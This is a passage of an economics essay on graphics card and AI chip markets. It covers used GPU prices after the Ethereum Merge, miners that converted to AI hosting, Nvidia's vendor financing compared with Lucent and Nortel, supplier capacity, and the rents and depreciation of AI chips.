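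Ethereum made the change, known as the Merge, on 15 September 2022. About 20 million graphics cards had been mining it, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, and afterwards most could earn less than 50 cents a day from other coins. Jon Peddie Research counted nearly 50 million desktop cards shipped in 2021, so miners held the equivalent of almost five months of sales during the boom.

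Used prices had been falling for months, probably because miners knew what was coming and sold early. The table gives average eBay prices for two popular cards.

| Card | Early 2022 | August 2022 | Two weeks before the Merge | Week after the Merge | Price at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | $1,000 | $665 | $609 | $576 | $700 (2020) |
| AMD RX 5700 XT | | $276 | $218 | $198 | $399 (2019) |

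The price of the RX 5700 XT, a favourite with miners, fell 28% in a few weeks. The card ended up cheaper than Nvidia's RTX 2060, although it was about 30% faster in games. In China, where dealers had charged three times the recommended price, merchants told the South China Morning Post that prices were at their "lowest level ever".

How well a miner did depended on the purchase price. Someone who paid $700 for an RTX 3080 in 2020 could mine for two years and still sell it for 82% of its cost, while someone who paid $2,100 lost almost three quarters of the price on resale. Both could find a buyer because millions of people wanted a card for games, but a Bitcoin machine that cost more to run than it earned had no such buyers.

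Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 44% from the previous quarter, to $2.04 billion, in the three months to July 2022, before the Merge. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* attributes the fall mainly to weak consumer spending and acknowledges that the company could not measure how much was due to mining. Gaming revenue fell another 23% in the next quarter, which included the first six weeks after the Merge. Nvidia thought that resold cards might have hurt demand, particularly for its cheaper models.

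Set against the same quarter a year earlier, the two slumps look alike.

| | Quarter ended January 2019 | Quarter ended October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming revenue | $0.95 billion (−45%) | $1.57 billion (−51%) |
| Data-centre revenue | $0.68 billion (+12%) | $3.83 billion (+31%) |
| Total revenue | $2.21 billion (−24%) | $5.93 billion (−17%) |
| Operating income | $0.29 billion (−73%) | $0.60 billion (−77%) |
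| Unsold inventory | $1.57 billion (+98%) | $4.45 billion (+99%) |

Nvidia also took $1.92 billion of inventory charges in the two quarters to October 2022, but not all of them were a cost of mining. The larger charge, $1.22 billion, related to both gaming and data-centre products, and Nvidia attributed the other $702 million largely to weak data-centre demand in China. Growing data-centre sales softened both slumps. Nvidia's revenue was flat in fiscal 2023, at $27 billion, and the generative AI boom then made gaming a small part of the company.

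### Why makers and owners want different things

Suppose gamers buy 100 graphics cards every year. In a boom year miners buy another 60, so the maker sells 160. Then mining ends, and miners sell 30 cards to gamers in each of the next two years. If every used card replaces the sale of a new one, the maker sells 70 a year, 56% fewer than in the boom year, even though gamers still buy 100.

| Cards the maker sells | Boom year | Next year | Year after | Total |
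|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no miners | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Miners resell their cards to gamers | 160 | 70 | 70 | 300 |
| Miners' cards are useless to gamers | 160 | 100 | 100 | 360 |

If gamers can use the miners' cards, the maker sells 60 cards earlier but no more over the three years than it would have without mining. If they can't, it sells 60 more cards in total.

The owner and the lender want used cards to hold their resale value. Suppose a card costs 500 and a bank has lent 300 against it. If the miner defaults and a gamer will pay 200 for the card, the bank loses 100. If nobody will buy it, the bank loses all 300. But the people who buy seized cards might otherwise have bought new ones from the chip maker.

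The conflict is milder if miners consider resale value when they buy. Suppose a card costs 200 to make and sells for 500, so the maker earns 300 on each. Selling 60 more at that price would earn it 18,000. But a miner who expects to resell a card to a gamer for 200 would pay only 300 for one that had no resale value. The maker would then earn 100 on each of the 60, or 6,000 in all. Miners who value resale therefore pay more for new cards, which makes up much of what the maker loses to used ones. In a boom, when a machine pays for itself in weeks, miners probably care very little about resale.

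The damage to the chip maker is also smaller because some people who buy a cheap used card would never have bought a new one, and because used cards are slower. If a used card does half the work of a new one, 30 used cards replace only 15 sales.

Nvidia has tried to keep the mining and gaming markets apart. The SEC found that in 2017 Nvidia's managers wanted to profit from miners and still protect the supply for gamers, so they launched a separate line of mining processors. In 2021 Nvidia again sold mining processors, which couldn't drive a screen, and limited how fast some new gaming cards could mine Ethereum. It said it wanted to leave more cards for gamers. Whether or not Nvidia intended this, miners also couldn't resell these processors to gamers in competition with its gaming cards. In the quarter to July 2021 Nvidia sold $266 million of them, against $3.06 billion of gaming products.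 Miners had good reason to prefer gaming cards, which they could resell.

Used AI chips would compete with new ones more directly than used mining chips did, because largely the same companies buy both. Owners can also rent out used chips cheaply instead of selling them. But if a new chip does four times as much work as an old one, 30 used chips can replace fewer than eight new ones, and a customer short of electricity may not want them at all. Rapid improvement therefore protects Nvidia from competition with its old chips by making them worth less to their owners and lenders.

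### From mining coins to renting out AI chips

Some miners rented out their graphics cards instead of selling them to gamers. Three former commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017, as Atlantic Crypto, to mine Ethereum with graphics cards. In 2019 it began renting cards to other users for work such as rendering film effects and machine learning. The mining cards gave it a start and some experience, but its growth came from new hardware. It borrowed heavily to buy large numbers of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. It is now the best-known neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips.

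Bitcoin miners could not reuse their chips at all, but they had land and a connection to the electricity grid, which can take years to get. A mining site is often little more than a row of sheds with fans, and the owner can switch it off when power is short. AI customers want chips that run without interruption, so a site that serves them needs backup power, liquid cooling and fast data links.

Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, went bankrupt in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June it agreed to adapt about 200 megawatts of its sites to house CoreWeave's chips for 12 years, in return for about $3.5 billion. CoreWeave agreed to pay for the work and deduct about $300 million of the cost, or $1.5 million a megawatt, from its rent. The full cost was probably several times that, since new data-centre space for AI commonly costs $10 million or more a megawatt,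 excluding chips. Days after the deal, CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific for about $1 billion, and Core Scientific refused. In July 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in its own shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down.

IREN, an Australian company then called Iris Energy, had financed many of its mining machines with loans that gave the lender a claim only on the machines and what they earned. In November 2022 the machines were earning about $2 million a month, but the loan payments were $7 million. IREN stopped paying, which left the lender with only the machines, and kept its sites. Three years later Microsoft agreed to pay IREN $9.7 billion over five years for AI computing at its site in Childress, Texas. To supply it, IREN ordered $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment from Dell for about 200 megawatts. That is about $29 million a megawatt, far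 more than the cost of any work on the buildings.

These conversions depended on good timing. ChatGPT came out eleven weeks after the Merge, and within months AI companies were competing for the power connections that struggling miners held. Many miners never converted, because their sites were too remote, their power was too unreliable or they could not raise the money. If AI chips were in surplus, their owners would need another industry to want their sites as much as AI companies wanted the miners'.

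## When sellers finance their buyers: Lucent, Nortel and Nvidia

IREN could order its AI equipment because Microsoft had agreed to pay for the computing. Many companies that want to build data centres have no customer like Microsoft, so banks hesitate to lend to them. A supplier that wants the order can help them pay by lending the money itself, guaranteeing their debts or buying their shares. Telecom suppliers did this on a large scale in the late 1990s, and Nvidia does it now.

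### How lending adds to sales and then to losses

Suppose a supplier spends 60 to make a piece of equipment and sells it for 100 to a customer with no money, lending the customer the full 100. The supplier immediately reports a sale of 100 and a profit of 40, although it has spent 60 and received no cash. If the customer repays, the supplier has won a sale it would otherwise have missed. If the customer fails and the equipment resells for 20, the supplier has lost 40, since it spent 60 and got back 20. Its accounts will show a loss of 80 on the loan, because they also reverse the 40 of profit reported earlier.

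A supplier with a high margin risks less. If the equipment cost only 25 to make, the same failure would cost the supplier 5. That gives a company like Nvidia a good reason to finance weak customers, but only those who could not have bought the equipment otherwise. If the customer could have borrowed from a bank, the supplier has risked 80 on a sale it could have made without lending.

Customers also tend to fail at the same time, when orders are falling. Suppose the supplier sells 80 a year to established customers who pay cash, and in each of two boom years sells another 40 to start-ups on credit. In the third year the established customers halve their orders and the start-ups go bankrupt. The supplier recovers a fifth of what it lent them. Profit here is before research and overheads.

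| | Boom, year 1 | Boom, year 2 | Bust | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales without lending | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| Sales with lending | 120 | 120 | 40 | 280 |
| Profit without lending | 32 | 32 | 16 | 80 |
| Profit with lending | 48 | 48 | −48 | 48 |

Lending raises reported profit by half in the boom. In the bust, sales fall by 67% instead of 50%, and the loan losses turn a small profit into a large loss. The supplier may also get fewer orders later, because whoever buys the start-ups' used equipment needs less new equipment. Nvidia had the same problem with miners' used graphics cards.

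### What Lucent and Nortel lost

By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 28% of that year's sales. Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion, or about 11% of its sales. Much of this credit was for new carriers that were building networks ahead of their revenue.

Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio. After Lucent refused it a further advance, Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. The court treated Lucent as an insider because of this control over Winstar, and ordered it to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid four months before the bankruptcy. Lucent lost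 that money as well as what Winstar still owed.

Lucent set aside about $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001 and another $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002. The $3.5 billion total is 43% of the credit it had promised customers at the peak. Customers never drew all of that credit, so Lucent probably lost a larger share of what it actually lent, although the $3.5 billion also includes ordinary unpaid bills. Nortel also reported its losses on loans and unpaid bills together, so the share of its loans that it lost is hard to establish.

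The loan losses were large, but Lucent's net losses in those two years were eight times as high. The loans did more damage through their timing, because Lucent had to find cash for customers who could not repay while its own sales were collapsing. By then, banks that might once have bought the loans no longer wanted them.

### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs and made a net profit of $65.3 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, which is a week longer than usual. Nvidia also raised its forecast for sales growth in the year to January 2028 from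 70% to 75%.

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it has to reserve its suppliers' capacity well ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Nvidia, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*), $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that memory chips account for most of the latest jump, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

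*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion in October, or $540 billion including its promises to customers. The $390 billion is better compared with July's total of $366 billion, which covers supply as well as cloud services, leases, investments and building work for Nvidia's own use. On that basis, commitments grew by about 7%. Comparing it with July's $279 billion for supply alone would give a rise of 40% in one quarter, but the October figure probably covers more than supply. If it didn't, everything else except guarantees would have had to shrink from $143 billion to about $32 billion in three months.

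Of the $279 billion, $92 billion falls due by January 2027, $87 billion in the year after that, $88 billion in the next and $12 billion later, according to Nvidia's report for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026). These sums are not excessive if the forecasts hold, because sales would then be about $740 billion in the year to January 2028. At current margins, the parts and manufacturing for those sales would cost about $185 billion, more than twice the $87 billion Nvidia had committed for that year.

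Some of the commitments are less binding than others. Nvidia lets suppliers buy materials according to criteria it sets. In certain cases it can cancel, postpone or change the arrangement before placing a firm order, though it may have to pay. It does not disclose what share it could cancel.

Orders for one Nvidia product have already stopped suddenly. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase obligations it could no longer use. The charge was less than the $5.5 billion it had expected because it could reuse some of the materials. This was easier to handle than a general glut would be, because demand for Nvidia's other chips was growing fast.

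### What Nvidia has promised for its customers

The Information, a technology news site, has put Nvidia's lease guarantees, capacity promises and equity stakes in neoclouds at over $170 billion. The table lists the main promises as of July 2026, plus the guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which Nvidia signed in August and disclosed in the same report.

| Promise | Most Nvidia could owe | What would make it pay | When |
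|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for the Ohio campus | $105 billion | OpenAI's affiliate defaults on rent or power payments | From the year to January 2029, over 20-year leases |
| Capacity promises to neoclouds | $36 billion | No other customer rents the capacity | $6 billion in the year to January 2028, the rest later |
| Investments in private companies | $25 billion | The companies meet certain conditions | $18 billion by January 2027 |
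| Data-centre leases it expects to pass on | $20 billion | Nobody takes the leases over | $17 billion of it after January 2031 |
| Lease guarantees for neoclouds | $3.5 billion | A neocloud defaults on its data-centre lease | Over five to seven years |

The $530 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline can mislead because it adds together all of Nvidia's commitments and guarantees in July. More than half of it is money Nvidia expects to spend on parts for its own products, and only $108.5 billion was guarantees. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that the ceiling on guarantees had risen to $118 billion by late October and that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under them.

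Nvidia's capacity promises help neoclouds borrow money to buy its chips. If a bank worries that nobody will rent the chips, Nvidia satisfies it by promising to rent a minimum part of the data centre's capacity itself. The neocloud can take this capacity away from Nvidia if other customers offer a better price. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers rent capacity, and under some conditions Nvidia gets a share of the rent.

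Suppose a neocloud pays Nvidia 100 for chips that cost 25 to make, and Nvidia promises to rent half of them, if the neocloud asks, for a total of 12 a year for four years. If the market rent for that half is 20, the neocloud rents them to somebody else and Nvidia pays nothing. If the market rent falls to 5, the neocloud has Nvidia rent them for 12. Nvidia can use the chips or rent them out for 5, so it loses 7 a year, or 28 in all. The promise works like a price cut that customers receive only in a glut. Here it lowers the effective price of the chips from 100 to 72 and Nvidia's profit from 75 to 47.

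Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in August that independent lenders judge every deal on its merits and said "We're not making loans", as Fortune (2026) reports. She added that Nvidia gets paid twice, for the hardware and from the rent. Unlike Lucent, which paid out cash before it knew whether a customer would survive, Nvidia does not lend the money. But it has taken over much of the risk that rents will fall, and nobody can see what that risk costs during a boom. Kress also argued that another customer can use the equipment if a partner's plans change. This is true when one neocloud fails in a strong market, but in a glut every neocloud would be looking for customers at once.

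### The Ohio guarantee

SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building data centres for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in nine phases. Nvidia will guarantee part of the rent and power payments, up to $105 billion in total. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts later.

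Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that Nvidia had considered a much larger guarantee during the negotiations, of as much as $250 billion. Nvidia's quarterly report describes the guarantee as a promise to pay defined portions of the lease and power payments if the tenant defaults in certain ways. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says it covers the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent, but the quarterly report is the better authority.

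Each part of the guarantee takes effect only when Nvidia's partners finish a phase and its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in the year to January 2029. If demand for AI collapsed in 2027 and construction stopped, most of the $105 billion guarantee would never take effect. A slump in the early 2030s would be much worse for Nvidia, because more phases would be open and OpenAI would have paid off little of its leases. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia is exposed mainly if OpenAI stays financially weak.

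Nvidia could lose at most about $25 billion a gigawatt. IREN paid Dell about $29 billion a gigawatt for chips and related equipment, so the maximum loss is roughly what the first set of equipment would sell for. The comparison is crude, since newer systems cost more and other companies supply part of them. Over a 20-year lease, OpenAI would replace its chips several times, and Nvidia would keep about three quarters of each sale. The deal could be very profitable for Nvidia even if OpenAI defaulted late, but a default soon after the site opened could wipe out the profit on the first set.

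On a call in November, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, explained when Nvidia's support applies. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the Ohio guarantee takes effect only once the customer's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, so Nvidia owes nothing if a project stalls before then. Other coverage of the call reports that these conditions apply to Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds. Kress said that they were existing terms, not a change of policy, and that Nvidia was carefully considering which companies to help.

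The conditions protect Nvidia from paying for projects that never start, but not from losses on projects that open and then lose their customers. Lucent lost most of its money that way, on companies such as Winstar, which had a working network.

Nvidia could lose money on its $20 billion of data-centre leases even if no customer defaults. It signed the leases itself, for about fifteen years each, and expects to pass them on to other companies when the buildings are ready in 2027 to 2029. If no other company takes them, Nvidia will owe the rent.

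### Shares and unpaid bills

Nvidia also invests in its customers. In July it held about $99 billion of shares in other companies, up from about $40 billion six months earlier. It bought $42 billion of shares in those six months, and rising prices and a few sales account for the rest of the change. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, describes these holdings as stakes in the AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips.

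Some of the money Nvidia invests presumably returns to it as orders. Unlike a loan, an investment never has to be repaid, so it cannot push the customer into default. But Nvidia has no claim on the customer's chips and will probably get nothing if the customer fails. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of the $141.4 billion that Nvidia earned before tax in the first half of its fiscal year. In a slump, those gains would turn into losses just as Nvidia's sales fell, and it could not sell quickly because restrictions applied to $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held.

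Giving customers longer to pay is the simplest form of seller financing. Nvidia normally expects payment soon after delivery, but it has given some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion in January. Tunguz calculates that its average collection time rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. Five customers owed 70% of the total. They are large and have good credit, so they will probably pay, but when longer payment terms raise a company's sales, some of those sales would otherwise have come in later quarters.

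### How Nvidia differs from Lucent

Nvidia's support for customers is about twice as large as Lucent's was relative to sales, but far smaller relative to cash flow. In the table, this support consists of Nvidia's guarantees, its capacity promises and the leases it expects to pass on.

| | Lucent, year to September 2000 | Nvidia, year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $29 billion | $303 billion |
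| Share kept after production costs | About 40% | About 75% |
| Support for customers | $8.1 billion | $164.5 billion |
| Support as a share of sales | 28% | 54% |
| Cash from operations | Almost none | $134 billion |

Nvidia could cover the $164.5 billion with about fifteen months of cash flow at the latest year's rate, and it will not have to pay most of it for years, if ever. Lucent's operations brought in almost no cash in its peak year and used more than $3 billion in the next. A supplier whose operations bring in so little cash has to borrow to help its customers, which soon worries its own lenders too.

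Nvidia's customers are also financially stronger on average. The largest cloud and internet companies supplied 55% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and they can pay from their own profits. But their share is shrinking, because sales to them grew 13% from the previous quarter while sales to all other data-centre customers, including the neoclouds, grew 25%. Kress estimates that the leading AI labs account for about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. That figure understates their importance, since the labs also rent much of the capacity that the cloud companies buy. Strong customers reduce loan losses, but they can stop ordering as easily as weak ones. Lucent's biggest customers were established telephone companies, and they stopped ordering.

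Nvidia is less cautious with its cash than these figures suggest. In the six months to July it spent $45 billion on share buybacks and dividends, on top of the $42 billion it invested in other companies. Together these exceeded the $74 billion its operations brought in, and in June it borrowed $25 billion. At the end of July it still had $57 billion in cash and safe securities, against debts of $33 billion. In September the board approved another $150 billion of buybacks. Nvidia could stop these at any time and keep the cash, but in a slump it couldn't use money it had already paid to shareholders.

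A rough test is to apply Nortel's 66% fall in sales to Nvidia. If Nvidia's forecast holds, its sales will be about $424 billion in the year to January 2027, and such a fall would cut them to $144 billion the next year. Nvidia had committed $87 billion to suppliers for that next year, and its research and other operating costs were running at $37 billion a year in October. Even if it had to pay for everything it had ordered, it would have $20 billion left. If it also had to halve its prices, sales would be $72 billion and it would lose $52 billion, almost as much as the cash and safe securities it held in July.

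The second case is severe, and Nvidia could probably cancel some orders and use some of the parts later. Its capacity promises to neoclouds would cost at most $6 billion in the same year. Over the next two years or so, Nvidia therefore has more money at risk from its promises to suppliers than from its promises to customers. The balance shifts later in the decade, when most of the current supply commitments will have expired and the guarantees in Ohio begin.

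### Which chip capacity could switch to other products

How badly a slump hurts the suppliers depends on what else their equipment can make, the same question that faces the owners of fibre and solar factories. Making an AI chip takes three kinds of capacity. Lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals, print circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that the processor can read them quickly. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and several of these stacks close together on a single base.

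Wafer lines convert most easily. TSMC uses the same types of machine to make AI, phone and PC processors. To switch between them, it has to change the masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and adjust some steps. It has also moved equipment between generations, for instance by converting part of its 5-nanometre capacity to make 3-nanometre chips. But to fill converted lines, TSMC needs customers with finished designs and a reason to order more. Apple and Qualcomm already buy as many advanced phone chips as they can sell, and cheaper chips wouldn't lead people to buy a second phone. TSMC would fill some of the space by moving customers from older lines to newer ones at lower prices, which would leave the older lines emptier.

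**Advanced packaging** has far fewer other uses. TSMC developed the main method, which it calls CoWoS, for processors that need very fast links to memory. Some network and server chips use it, but phone chips generally use other methods. If orders for AI chips stopped, much of this capacity would stand idle or serve Nvidia's rivals, such as AMD and the companies that design AI chips for Google. The loss would be smaller than from idle wafer factories, because packaging plants cost far less. In 2025 TSMC planned to spend about 70% of its investment budget on advanced wafer lines and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, mask-making and similar work.

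**Memory lines** that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can switch back to ordinary memory, but this would have the awkward side effect of raising output. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from the same kind of wafer as the memory in PCs and phones. The machines that drill connections through each HBM chip and stack the chips would be left over, but the rest of the line could keep working. Micron has said that a wafer yields about three times as many bits of ordinary memory as of HBM, because HBM chips are larger and more of them fail.

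If a memory maker uses 80 of every 100 wafers for ordinary memory and 20 for HBM, moving ten wafers from HBM to ordinary memory halves its HBM output and raises its ordinary memory output by 12.5%. Demand for memory grows slowly and responds little to price in the short run, so an increase of that size could push prices down sharply. In the slump of 2022 and 2023, PC and phone makers only ran down their stocks for a few quarters, yet Micron's sales halved in fiscal 2023, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, and it lost $5.8 billion.

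An AI slump would therefore also help buyers who have nothing to do with AI. Makers of PCs and phones, who paid much more for memory in 2026 partly because memory makers had moved wafers to HBM, would get cheaper memory and better access to TSMC's newest lines. Nvidia's rivals would get both too. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's orders as a strategy that denies them enough production capacity.

### Who pays if the orders stop

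Nvidia would pay first, up to the limit of its firm orders, because its commitments exist partly to persuade suppliers to build. Beyond that, TSMC and the memory makers would bear the cost of factories they had built expecting further orders. The contracts may not protect them fully, since a customer can pay to end one early, as Suntech did with its ten-year wafer contract. A memory maker that hopes to supply a customer for another twenty years would find it hard to insist on full payment, and would probably accept later delivery or a lower price instead.

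TSMC is better placed than the memory makers, since it can move most of its wafer lines to other customers and has few serious competitors for advanced chips. The memory makers compete with one another to sell nearly interchangeable products, and their share of Nvidia's commitments has been growing. They have also sold much of their future output in advance, so they may feel safer building new factories than if they had to guess at demand.

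The companies that make machines for these factories, such as the Dutch firm ASML, have no such contracts with Nvidia. They are one step further from the people who use AI, as JDS Uniphase was from the carriers' customers. If TSMC and the memory makers could meet several years of demand by converting what they had, they would order very few new machines.

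## How fast AI chips lose value

Chip makers and their suppliers get most of their money when they sell, while the owner of an AI chip has to earn back the purchase price by renting it out.

### The rent an owner needs

The break-even rent is the hourly price at which an owner neither gains nor loses:

break-even rent = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) ÷ hours rented per year + running cost per hour

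The interest rate is the return that lenders and shareholders expect, and the yearly loss of value is the fall in the chip's resale price as a share of its purchase price. If a $30,000 chip loses 25% of its price in a year and interest is 10%, the owner needs $10,500 a year to cover both. If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year, that comes to $1.50 per rented hour.

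Running costs add less to the break-even rent. An eight-chip server built around Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, draws up to about 10 kilowatts. With cooling, one chip's share is around 1.6 kilowatts, which costs 13 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and networking might bring the running cost to 30 cents an hour, which would raise the break-even rent to $1.80 an hour.

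The table shows how the $1.50 changes under other assumptions, still without running cost.

| Yearly loss of value | Rented 80% of the time | Rented 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.86 | $1.37 |
| 25% | $1.50 | $2.40 |
| 50% | $2.57 | $4.11 |

In a glut, chips would lose value faster and stand idle more often, which would move their owner towards the bottom right of the table. The market rent would also fall.

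Like the owners of idle fibre, an owner who can't get $1.80 an hour will accept less. At $1 an hour the chip brings in 70 cents more than it costs to run, or about $4,900 a year, which is less than half of the $10,500 the owner needs. Owners have no reason to switch off a chip like this one until the rent falls to 30 cents, a drop of more than 80%, so low rents don't reduce the supply before then.

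A buyer who pays $10,000 for the same chip second-hand needs only 80 cents an hour, on the same assumptions about interest and loss of value.

### Failure, obsolescence and accounting

People who argue about how long AI chips last often mean different things. They may mean the time until a chip breaks, until it is no longer worth the electricity it uses, or until its owner has fully depreciated it in the accounts.

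Chips do break, but age alone does not seem to stop them working. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, and in September 2026 customers were renting 90% of the A100s offered by the companies covered in Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026). Companies don't offer broken chips for rent, so the figure shows that six-year-old chips can still work but doesn't show how many of them do.

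Chips usually become obsolete before they wear out, as happened to the Bitcoin machines that no longer earned enough to pay for their electricity. For example, an old chip might do one unit of work an hour and cost 30 cents an hour to run, while a new one does five units an hour, costs 50 cents an hour to run and must rent for $4 an hour to break even. At that rent, a unit of work on the new chip costs 80 cents, so customers will pay up to 80 cents an hour for the old chip. That leaves its owner up to 50 cents an hour after running costs.

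Suppose that in a glut the owners of new chips compete the rent down to $1 an hour, so that a unit of work costs 20 cents. Customers won't pay more than that for work on the old chip, so its owner would lose 10 cents an hour by running it, while the new chip's owner would still earn 50 cents an hour after running costs. If customers want enough work done to need the old chips as well, a unit of work has to cost at least 30 cents, and the new chip rents for at least $1.50 an hour. Otherwise owners shut down the oldest chips first, however well their rents held up before the glut.

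A company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it, charging part of the price against profit each year. The number of years it chooses affects its reported profit, but not what the chip can earn. A $30,000 chip reduces profit by $10,000 a year over three years, or $5,000 a year over six. The total is the same, but the longer period lets the company report more of its profit earlier. A company that buys more chips every year will report higher profits than it would with the shorter period for as long as its purchases keep growing.

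Several big companies have lengthened the lives they assume for servers. According to The Economist, as quoted on DSHR's Blog, Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in 2025. Amazon then went back to five years for some equipment, a change it expected to cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%.

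### What renters have paid

When demand for generative AI took off in 2023, customers who could find an H100 paid as much as $8 an hour to rent one. Supply then caught up, many small companies entered the rental business, and by late 2024 some marketplaces listed the H100 for under $2. In 2025 it mostly rented for between $2 and $2.50. An owner who paid $30,000 for an H100 could earn that back in about seven months at $8 an hour, but would need two and a half years at $2, before interest.

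In March 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang joked that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is the next. Blackwell's own rents were also falling. The first Blackwell chip on the rental market, the B200, probably cost about $50,000 when it came out in late 2024, according to an analysis by the journalist Bryce Elder quoted on DSHR's Blog. It rented for around $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and for as little as $2.80 by that autumn. With running costs of 40 cents an hour and the earlier assumptions, its break-even rent was $2.90. Although AI spending was growing very quickly that year, competition cut the cheapest rents to roughly the break-even level.

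Older AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026. Companies that could not get enough Blackwell chips rented Hoppers instead, and the H100's rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on Ornn's prices. The A100, which is older still, cost 20% more to rent on 1 September than on 1 March. Over the same months, the number of A100s on offer grew 13% and the share being rented rose from 74% to 90%, so customers were renting about 37% more of them at a higher price.

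In November, rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips on multi-year contracts fell 30% to 40% within weeks. The Information reported the fall in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, and the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) gives the details in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Rents fell partly because a new American export-control order left more chips for customers in the United States, and partly because higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced demand from AI companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, though Musk said that rents for large clusters used to train models were still rising.

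On-demand rents, which customers pay by the hour without a commitment, were much higher in November than in September for two of the three chips below. The November figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and may have been calculated differently from Ornn's, so the changes are approximate.

| Chip | Early September 2026 | 28 November 2026 | Change |
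|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% |
| H200 (2023) | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% |
| B200 (2024) | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% |

Hourly rents can rise while contract rents fall. A customer who signs for three years is also paying for computing in 2029, so a lower contract rent can mean that people expect the shortage to ease. There are early signs that some customers have rented too much. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI start-ups quietly looking for someone to take over servers they had rented. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that Anthropic had handed back chips. The market is still far from a glut, since renting a B200 on demand costs more than three times what it did a year earlier.

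### Why the price indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour by one measure and $3.53 by another, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure is an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which gives more weight to the biggest rentals. The higher figure is the median of 36 rates advertised by 34 companies.

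Part of the gap probably comes from negotiated discounts, but weighting by the number of chips could alone produce all of it. Suppose three companies charge exactly what they advertise. One rents out 800 chips at $2.50, another rents out 150 at $3.50, and the third rents out 50 at $4.50. The median advertised rate is $3.50, but the average over all 1,000 chips is $2.75.

The transaction index is the better figure for an owner of thousands of chips to compare with the break-even rent, while a laboratory that wants eight chips for a week will pay closer to the advertised rate. The choice of index matters more when the market is weak. In October both figures were well above $1.80, but in 2025 a gap as large as the one between them could have made the difference between a profit and a loss.

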